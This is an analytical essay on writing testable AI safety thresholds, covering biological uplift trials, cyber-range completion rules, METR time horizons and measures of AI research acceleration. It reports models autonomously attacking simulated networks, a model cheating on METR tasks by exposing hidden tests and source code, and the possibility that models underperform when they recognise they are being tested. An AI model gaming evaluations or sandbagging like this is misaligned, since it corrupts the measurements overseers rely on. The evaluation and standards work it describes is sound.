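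Anthropic later came close to using the draft clause when it set a ratio of 2 in advance as a warning signal for trials of written laboratory protocols. Anterola and colleagues report ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for its successor, Opus 4.5, without intervals. Taken at face value, the second figure is just under the limit. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

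If each arm had ten people and individual scores typically varied by half the average, an invented but plausible spread, the interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.2 to 3.2. Such a trial could not distinguish 1.97 from 1.82, or either of them from 2.5. Anterola and colleagues say the apparent drop for Opus 4.6 could likewise be noise. Another possible explanation, they add, is that recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may perform worse when they do.

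Anthropic has since reported results on a different scale. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released with the model in April 2026, covers separate trials on virology protocols and on a catastrophic scenario. In the protocol trial, graders counted critical failures. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a private summary of the card, gives averages of 11.6 for people with only the internet and 4.3 for those with the model. *RSP Evaluations*, another private summary, also gives 4.3 for those with the model and adds that nobody produced a complete protocol.

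Whether this is more than a doubling depends on what one counts. People with the internet alone made 2.7 times as many critical failures as people with the model. If the protocol had 20 points at which someone could fail critically (the real number may differ), the internet group got 8.4 of them right and the model group 15.7, a ratio of 1.9. With 100 such points, the ratio would be 1.1. A clause that sets the limit at "k times the baseline" therefore has no fixed meaning until the standard defines the score.

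Trials with experts will be harder still. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced teams. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on the later model Claude Mythos 5.1 and notes how much Anthropic's decision on that threshold depended on evaluations run by people. There are far fewer suitable experts than undergraduates. According to METR's account, success is also harder to define in novel research than in an established procedure, and such studies need stricter oversight because the work could be misused.

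### What would people have done without the model?

OpenAI's 2021 baseline has the advantage of being fixed, but a study run in 2026 cannot give its control group the internet of 2021. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the study's devices and network. Their control arm still had four more years of websites and videos than OpenAI's baseline allows, which matters because both arms rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. Four of the 76 people in the control arm also reported occasionally using AI tools.

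An assessor could reuse the results of an old control group, but the comparison would then lose the benefit of random assignment. A difference between recruits in 2025 and 2027, or between two laboratories, would look like an effect of the model. New recruits may also have learned some biology from AI systems before the trial, and a firewall cannot remove that knowledge.

The alternative is a moving baseline, set by whatever is publicly available at the time of the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an association of AI developers, placed the thresholds of Amazon and Meta in this group. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 9% with one model and 16% with its successor. With k at 2, the first model passes because its success rate is 1.8 times that of the internet alone. Once that model is on sale, it becomes part of the baseline,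 and the successor passes because its rate is only about 1.8 times the first model's. Both models pass, even though the successor's rate is 3.2 times the original level.

The Frontier Model Forum recognises that a fixed year prevents this, but warns that it may become too inflexible as the surrounding risks change. The Forum left open both the choice of baseline and the meaning of "significant" uplift. The best compromise for a standard is probably a fixed list of permitted tools, with a new control group in every trial. The list would only approximate the tools of an earlier year, but it would be the same for every developer.

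### Stand-in tasks and written tests

Task T has to be a harmless proxy for making a weapon. The Active Site trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst-case estimate.

An attack is a chain of stages, and its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If three stages have chances of 50%, 50% and 2%, the attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. If a model makes success at the first stage certain, that rises to 1%. Uplift is then 2 when measured as a ratio, which reaches the limit in the draft clause, but only half a percentage point when measured as a difference, because the last stage is still very hard. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues argue that a limit should depend on help with the bottlenecks,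 which in biology are mostly physical work and practical skill, and not on help with stages where models already give plenty of information.

Results on written tasks differ greatly from those in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices on eight sets of written or computer-based problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This clearly fails the draft clause with k at 2, because even the lower end of the interval is above the limit. The laboratory trial, reported in the same month, does not establish a failure under any reasonable decision rule, so the committee's choice of task would matter more here than its choice of k.

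The results of both trials also depended on people's skill in using the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped. Participants had four hours of training in using language models. More practice, or better software around the models, might have raised the result without any change to the models.

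Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations from the Active Site trial and found a cause for the gap besides the usual explanation, which is that laboratory work needs practical know-how that text cannot convey. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants in the model arm as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The models had often given wrong advice, and only 29 participants had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those, 12 (41%) succeeded.

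That percentage is probably an overestimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue more broadly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that inexperience is weak protection, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Neither analysis measures uplift. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence concerns systems that developers have since replaced several times.

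Written tests of the model alone are much faster, and developers have used them as indicators. They were most useful while models did badly, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to replace one. That reassurance has gone, because the latest models outscore experts on the best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on troubleshooting experiments. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with language models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Evidently a model can score well without its user scoring well, and its score is even weaker evidence that the user would succeed in a laboratory.

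Anterola and colleagues looked for an indicator that could support a common limit. It had to be unsaturated (better models can still score higher), validated by parties other than its maker, and relevant to the whole chain from idea to release. They found none that met all three conditions. The main candidates compare as follows.

| Indicator | Room for higher scores | Use beyond one developer | Part of the chain |
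|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | One middle stage |
| Long written questions on biological threats | No | Yes, by their assessment | Planning |
| ProtocolQA, on faults in laboratory protocols | Little | Yes, by their assessment | Early and middle stages |
| TroubleshootingBench | Yes | No, OpenAI only | Middle stages |
| Anthropic's test of biological sequence design | Yes | No, Anthropic only | One middle stage |
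| Anthropic's uplift trials | Does not apply | No, Anthropic only | Nearly all |

Newer tests still do not measure how much a model helps a person. CAISSI, the US government's AI testing and standards centre, worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions kept secret so that models cannot train on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models answer about 67% correctly. Scale describes the test as a way to study uplift for novices, but the published scores come from models working alone, with no group of novices for comparison. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data. These are closer to bench work than a quiz is, but they also test only the model.

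An indicator could become useful for a standard if repeated trials showed how its scores relate to uplift, but so far there has been only one large laboratory trial. Even a well-measured ratio would not determine k. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

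### What a clause could require

A committee could write a verifiable requirement on the trial itself:

*The developer shall have an independent laboratory test the model, with its safeguards removed, under protocol P with at least N participants in each arm. The laboratory shall report the success rate in each arm, their ratio with its 95% interval, and every deviation from the protocol.*

Protocol P would have to specify who counts as a novice, how much training they receive with the model, which tools the control arm may use, the proxy tasks, and the pass mark for each task. It would also have to name the main measure and the statistical method before recruitment starts, because a developer who can choose among several measures afterwards will usually find one that makes the model look harmless. N must also be fixed in advance, so that nobody can stop a trial when the results look favourable.

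A further sentence could attach a consequence to the result:

*Unless the upper end of the interval is below k, the developer shall apply safeguards S.*

Two assessors with the same trial report would reach the same verdict, and a small trial would no longer help the developer, because it produces a wide interval. But many harmless models would also need the safeguards. With k at 2, a control success rate of 5% and 620 people in each arm, a model that gives no help would fail one trial in five. A model with a true ratio of 1.4 would fail about two in three. The models in the Active Site trial would have needed the safeguards, even though fewer people succeeded with them than without.

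That may be acceptable if the safeguards are cheap and the harm they prevent is very large. But the developer would then be applying them mostly because nobody had run a big enough trial, and a committee could achieve nearly the same result by requiring safeguards for every model above some score on a written test. A trial is more useful when a developer wants to be released from the safeguards. The developer would then pay for the several hundred participants, since it benefits from the result.

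## Can a cyber threshold be written as a test score?

Cyber attack is the dangerous capability best suited to a result clause. A tester can let a model attack a simulated network from start to finish without recruiting volunteers, and software can record whether the attack succeeded. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used a test of this kind to propose a common floor for all developers. Their proposal is close enough to a clause that a committee could debate its numbers.

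### A 32-step attack

The test, The Last Ones, comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. It is a cyber range, a simulated network with vulnerabilities for the model to exploit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the range as having about 20 machines in four subnets and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

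The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must scout the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model runs in a standard agent program with Kali Linux, a widely used collection of hacking tools. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

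AISI publishes the average number of steps a model completes and the number of attempts in which it completes all 32 steps. A clause could set a limit on either figure. The average uses more information from each attempt, but AISI notes that it doesn't show why a model stalled. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to sustain a long operation. A full completion is easier to interpret because the model has carried out the whole attack.

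### Completions by model

No model had completed the range before April 2026, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model had completed it in three of ten attempts. AISI then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six completions in ten attempts for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview and three in ten for GPT-5.5. AISI did not explain the change in GPT-5.5's figure.

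AISI and CAISI, the American centre since renamed CAISSI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes also reported that four unnamed closed models had by then completed it, the best of them in six and seven attempts out of ten. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the counts.

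| Model | Evaluator and month (2026) | Completions | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI, April | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | AISI, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, April, as Axios reported | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | AISI, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
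| Best closed model, unnamed | UK AISI and CAISI, July | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar completion rates. If two models both had a true rate of 40%, one would still complete at least four more attempts than the other in about one comparison in nine. Anterola and colleagues compare six completions with two when they write that Mythos Preview "substantially exceeds" GPT-5.5. They also date the six completions to April, but the checkpoint that AISI tested in April had only three, and they pair the six with that checkpoint's average of 22 steps.

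The results for older models are even weaker. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 completed none of its 15 attempts, and they put its completion rate below 5%. But only five of those attempts had the full 100 million tokens, according to AISI, and five failures are compatible with a true completion rate of up to 52%.

### One completion is enough

Under the proposal, a developer has to apply enhanced safeguards once its model completes the whole chain at a rate distinguishable from zero. The token budget and the harness are fixed, because a larger budget can turn failures into completions, and testers register the number of attempts in advance. As a clause, this might read:

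*The developer shall have the model attempt The Last Ones n times, with harness A and at most 100 million tokens per attempt. If the lower Clopper–Pearson bound on the completion rate exceeds zero, the developer shall apply safeguards S.*

The Clopper–Pearson method calculates a confidence interval for a success rate from the number of successes. Its lower bound is the true rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. For one success in ten, that is the value of p at which

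1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives p ≈ 0.0025, or a quarter of one percent. For no successes, the lower bound is zero by definition.

Anterola and colleagues added the bound so that the verdict would not depend on "a single noisy draw", but it still does, because one completion puts the bound above zero however many attempts there are. With no completions, the bound is zero. The clause could therefore read "if the model completes the range in any attempt" without changing any verdict.

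A model that cannot complete the attack will not do so by luck, so this is less of a flaw than it seems. Unless the range has a fault, a completion proves that the model's true success rate is above zero, so the rule produces no false alarms. Chance can only make testers miss a capable model. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing all ten attempts. Testers would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a model succeed at least once.

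A success rate of 5% matters because an attacker can try again. A model with that rate is more likely than not to succeed at least once in 14 attempts. AISI estimates that a full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so 14 attempts would cost about $1,200. On a real network, however, an early failure might alert the owner.

Anterola and colleagues chose zero over a limit such as 5% partly because zero is harder to dispute, as any other figure has to be justified. But the number of attempts also sets an unstated limit. The rule has an even chance of catching a model with a true success rate of 6.7% if there are ten attempts, or 1.2% if there are 59. A committee that sets the number of attempts is therefore deciding how capable a model may be before it is likely to trigger safeguards.

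If the committee set a limit of 5% on the lower bound, a model would need three completions in ten attempts to exceed it, because two completions give a lower bound of 2.5% and three give 6.7%. One of the two published results for GPT-5.5 would exceed this limit and the other would not. The next table gives the chance that each rule triggers safeguards.

| True completion rate | Any completion in 10 attempts | Any completion in 59 attempts | At least 3 completions in 10 attempts |
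|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% | 32% |
| 60% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |

If a model completes the attack in one attempt out of five on average, the three-in-ten rule would miss it about two-thirds of the time. That makes it a poor safety rule, although it seems more statistically cautious than acting on a single success.

### Who bears the doubt?

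The stricter rule for the sagging table accepted only readings up to 1.8 mm. Measurement specialists call the margin between that figure and the 2 mm limit a guard band. It protects the buyer, because a doubtful table fails. An inspector could also place the band above the limit and reject only readings over 2.2 mm, so that a doubtful table passes. With no guard band, the inspector compares the reading directly with the limit, and the two parties share the risk of error.

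A rule based on the lower bound places the guard band on the developer's side, because it requires safeguards only when the evidence shows that the model is above the limit. At a limit of zero the band disappears, since one completion is enough to show this. At a limit of 5% with ten attempts, the band is very wide. The rule would not require safeguards for a model that completes two of the ten attempts, even though its observed rate of 20% is four times the limit.

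A committee could reverse the burden of proof:

*Unless n attempts show with 95% confidence that the model completes the range less than 5% of the time, the developer shall apply safeguards S.*

No model could pass this clause with ten attempts, because ten failures show only that the true completion rate is below 26%. After a test that small, even GPT-4o would need the safeguards, though it completed fewer than two of the 32 steps on average with a smaller token budget. To pass, a model has to fail 59 times in a row or complete the range no more than once in 93 attempts, so a developer would gain nothing from running a small test.

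Some harmless models would fail as well. A model with a true completion rate of 1% has a 45% chance of completing the range at least once in 59 attempts. If the standard allows one completion in 93 attempts, the chance of failing falls to 24%, and longer series of attempts can reduce it further.

Resolving doubt against the developer meant recruiting several hundred volunteers for an uplift study, but here it means running a program more times. At $85 each, 59 attempts cost about $5,000 and 93 cost about $8,000. Building and running the range costs extra, and newer models may cost more to test, but price is no longer a good argument for giving developers the benefit of the doubt.

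A standard must also define when a tester may stop. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimates are precise enough. Under the any-completion rule, a tester can safely stop at the first completion, because later attempts cannot change the verdict. But a developer must not be able to end the test after a lucky series of failures. The standard would also have to define in advance which technical faults justify repeating an attempt, because a developer that could discard any attempt it described as a technical failure could discard the completions.

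### April 2026

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were the first models to complete the range. OpenAI, which had a written cyber threshold, classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards to its release and opened a Trusted Access programme. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's results triggered no protocol in its policy. Anterola and colleagues point out that their floor would have required safeguards for both models.

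Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though it had no cyber threshold that required it to. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the company claimed the model was too powerful for general release and announced it alongside a security programme, Project Glasswing. The newer checkpoint went to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Withholding a model from general release is arguably a stronger measure than adding safeguards to one on sale, so the model had protection despite the lack of a threshold. However, Anthropic could have released it widely without breaching any cyber threshold of its own, and nobody outside the company could tell what result would lead it to restrict the next model.

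OpenAI's threshold was not a test score either. Anterola and colleagues write that GPT-5.5 clearly met a condition that OpenAI had specified in advance. One way to reach High is to automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, but The Last Ones is a weakly defended network, so completing it does not meet that condition on a strict reading. OpenAI could have relied on the definition's other example, the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, but that also required a judgment about which vulnerabilities count.

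Kimi K3 is a harder case for a common floor. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights, which would let anyone download, run and alter the model. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It succeeded once in ten attempts, which would have required stronger safeguards under the any-completion rule but not under the three-in-ten rule.

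It is unclear what those safeguards could be. AISI notes that monitoring and user bans require control over access, which a developer gives up when it releases the weights. It also notes that people with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Withholding the weights may be the only dependable safeguard. A committee would probably want more than ten attempts before it required a developer to do that because of one completion, and the tests would have to finish before release.

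### An undefended network

The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers built in a route to the goal, and the model starts inside the network. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems once someone has gained access. AISI cannot say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

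How much this matters depends on the harm the threshold is meant to prevent. Completing the range is weak evidence that a model can attack a power grid or a bank, but more reasonable evidence that it can commit crimes against small firms with poor security. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

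Failing a test also doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks the capability being tested. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three attempts out of ten, half its success rate on The Last Ones.

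More attempts would not correct for any of this. Fifty-nine runs on one range give a precise completion rate for that range, but they are evidence about only one network. To make a claim about company networks in general, a committee would need several ranges with different software and layouts, and it would have to decide whether completing one of them is enough to trigger the safeguards.

A model could also be dangerous without completing any range, for example by finding unknown flaws in widely used software. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system that found 203 such flaws in open-source programs. They therefore propose further levels above the first. One would use CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The best models solved about 20% of these tasks. Another level would cover autonomous attacks on hardened targets, but they had no established test for it.

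### How long a range lasts

Anterola and colleagues preferred The Last Ones partly because it was not yet saturated, and they gave the best average result as 22 of its 32 steps. In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI reported an average of 28.5 steps for the most capable American models.

Saturation makes a test less useful for ranking models, but it does less harm to the test's use as a minimum threshold. A test in which a table has to carry 100 kg remains useful after every good manufacturer can pass it, because it still catches the bad ones. Likewise, The Last Ones could still be used to identify when smaller developers and open-weight models reach the level of April 2026. For the leading developers, though, the clause would soon require safeguards for every new model, and a committee could no longer use it to decide which models need stronger ones.

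A higher threshold therefore needs a harder range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted route to the goal, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it the first time it was used. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

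Twelve successes in 12 attempts leave little doubt that the true rate is above 74%, and any of the decision rules would give the same result. The test also comes close to the wording of the second criterion for OpenAI's Critical level, which a model meets if it can devise and execute new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, "given only a high-level desired goal". AISI told the models that their objective was the password hash of an administrator account in the research domain, and gave them no hints. The models then designed experiments and built their own tools.

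The remaining doubts concern the range. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outer machines. The network had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's caution that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

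Another evaluator, Irregular, had reached a different conclusion about hardened targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were harder than AISI's or if the router fault explains the difference. A standard would have to list the defences that make a target hardened.

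AISI plans to correct the network isolation and test two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. This will make Zero Energy a better test, but the new results will not be directly comparable with those from the current version. A standard that uses the range has to name the version, and would have to be amended to adopt a newer one.

A committee could avoid some of this by fixing the number of attempts, the decision rule and the required defences in the standard, and leaving a technical body to supply and replace the range. This would help the standard keep up with the models, but the technical body would effectively set the threshold each time it chose a new range, because an easier range would trigger safeguards for less capable models.

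## Can autonomy and automated AI research be given a testable limit?

Software can record whether a model reached the goal of a cyber range, but autonomy, the ability to carry out long projects without supervision, has no comparable goal to check. Evaluators worry that an autonomous model might copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, which METR calls rogue replication, or take over the research that produces its successors. A limit on autonomy needs a scale, and the best-known one is METR's time horizon.

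### The time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, however long the model takes. METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of software and research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 shorter tasks. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write such a curve is

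P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the results, each model also has an 80% horizon. In this example it would be one hour.

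A committee could turn the measure into a result clause:

*If a model's 50% time horizon exceeds H hours on task suite V with harness A, the developer shall apply safeguards S.*

A reader outside the field can understand the number, and the clause works well for a model far below the limit. METR put OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It cited this figure when it judged the model a low risk for both automated research and rogue replication. If H were 40 hours, a working week, the model would have been below the limit under any reasonable decision rule.

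### Long tasks and cheating

The measure is much less reliable near such a limit. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite has over a hundred tasks, which take people between a few minutes and an entire day. A limit of 40 hours is beyond that range, so the assessor has to extend the curve past the data. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 70% of them. Its horizon is 37 hours if b is 1, so it needs no safeguards, but 87 hours if b is 0.5, so it does. The assessor would need reliable results on long tasks to tell the two curves apart, but Anterola and colleagues note that by May 2026 the suite had only a few tasks that the leading models could not complete.

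OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added another problem in June 2026, because its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) scored attempts in which it cheated. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some attempts it exploited the test environment to reveal hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The last column applies an H of 40 hours to the central estimate.

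| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None published | Yes |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

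Neither counting rule measures ability well. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating. If every cheating attempt counts as a failure, a model that cheats gets a lower horizon than an equally able one that doesn't, which is undesirable in a safety rule. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could shift the result without changing the model. A standard could instead require the tester to close the loophole and repeat the attempt. If too few valid attempts on long tasks remained, the standard could treat the model as above H.

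METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. An assessor applying the draft clause could not have used that evidence.

METR has since published an update, dated 20 November, to which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave the title *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warn in the full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks let the tests measure longer horizons, but timing three experts on a single 200-hour task takes 600 hours of work. If the test's designers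 estimate the length instead, the horizon depends partly on their judgement. Open-ended tasks can also require human graders. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful.

It is also unclear how well a model's horizon on test tasks predicts its performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests favour tidy tasks that software can mark as right or wrong. He cites data from inside OpenAI, where the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Even if he is right, the clause would still be verifiable, since the horizon would remain an indicator. But a committee choosing H has to know roughly what a model with that horizon can do in practice, and if the gap Naam reports keeps widening, no fixed conversion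 between test and real-work horizons will hold.

### Five times faster than trend

Thresholds on automated AI research can avoid this problem by measuring the research's effect on how fast AI improves. OpenAI's Critical level includes progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's threshold includes progress at twice the normal rate. Google DeepMind's threshold gives no figure. It refers to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

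Anterola and colleagues reconciled the three thresholds. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's wording describes 15 months of normal progress in 3 months, a gain of 12 months. Doubling the rate for a year gives 24 months of progress in 12, the same 12-month gain. For a common threshold, they chose the version that requires a more capable AI, which is a model that causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They reasoned that all three companies have implicitly accepted this threshold.

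The two versions can still lead to different conclusions. A company that sustained progress at four times the trend rate would never reach the common threshold, even though it would be moving twice as fast as Anthropic's wording requires.

To apply the threshold, an assessor first needs a measure of progress. Anterola and colleagues propose the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score and can take in harder tests as models improve. The next step is to fix the trend, r₀, as the slope of a company's scores over a set period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. The period must not move forward with time, because a steady acceleration would then raise the trend and hide itself. To detect a break, the assessor compares a new model's score C₂ with an earlier model's score C₁:

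r = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

The company has crossed the threshold if r is at least five times r₀ and the two models are at least three months apart.

Anterola and colleagues tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 on 24 November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 on 7 April 2026, 134 days later. That is a gain of about 43.6 points a year, compared with a trend of 16.4 points a year between two older models. The ratio is 2.7, well below the limit of five, and Mythos Preview would have needed a score of just over 175 to cross that limit. The scores, taken from the PDF of the system card, are not exact, and an error of one point in each of the four could put the ratio anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4. This does not matter for a limit of five but would matter a great deal for a limit of two or three.

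As a clause, the proposal might read:

*If the developer's newest model exceeds an earlier model's score on index I, the two models are at least three months apart, and the rate of increase is at least five times r₀, the developer shall apply safeguards S.*

Two assessors with the same scores and dates would get the same ratio, so this clause is easier to verify than any other draft clause on automated research. Its main weakness is that it applies late. As Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, the developer made the measured progress before the new model was available to help, so progress may be faster still once the model is in use. They see this as a reason every company should be able to accept the threshold as a minimum, but it is a serious defect in a rule meant to put safeguards in place before the danger arrives.

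A developer could also change the ratio by choosing when to release a model. If Mythos Preview had scored 176, the ratio would have been 5.2, or 4.2 if the model had been released 30 days later. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the day training ends, and they suggest outside audits where a company might delay a release.

The choice of trend matters as much as the choice of multiple. METR's original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, whereas Newsroom America gives four months for the plot that METR has now updated. The four-month rate is already 1.75 times as fast as the seven-month rate, but a committee that took the four-month rate as its trend would see no acceleration.

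### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

The most detailed attempt to measure such an acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that, over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal test scores, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was an acceleration of 1.9 times since October 2025. This is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

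| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | The Indian Express |
| System card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Infobae |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 | Lorica |
| Range across ways of analysing the tests | 1.1–2.9 | Lorica |
| METR's overall range | 1.3–3 | Infobae |

These figures are all well below five, so Anthropic would not have crossed the common threshold, but they leave it unclear whether it would have crossed its own limit of two. Anterola and colleagues cite research showing that the slope of the Epoch index changes little with the choice of tests. METR's results suggest that the *change* in slope, which any such threshold depends on, is much less stable.

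Anthropic's own estimates were also close to the threshold. In August 2026, the company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi).

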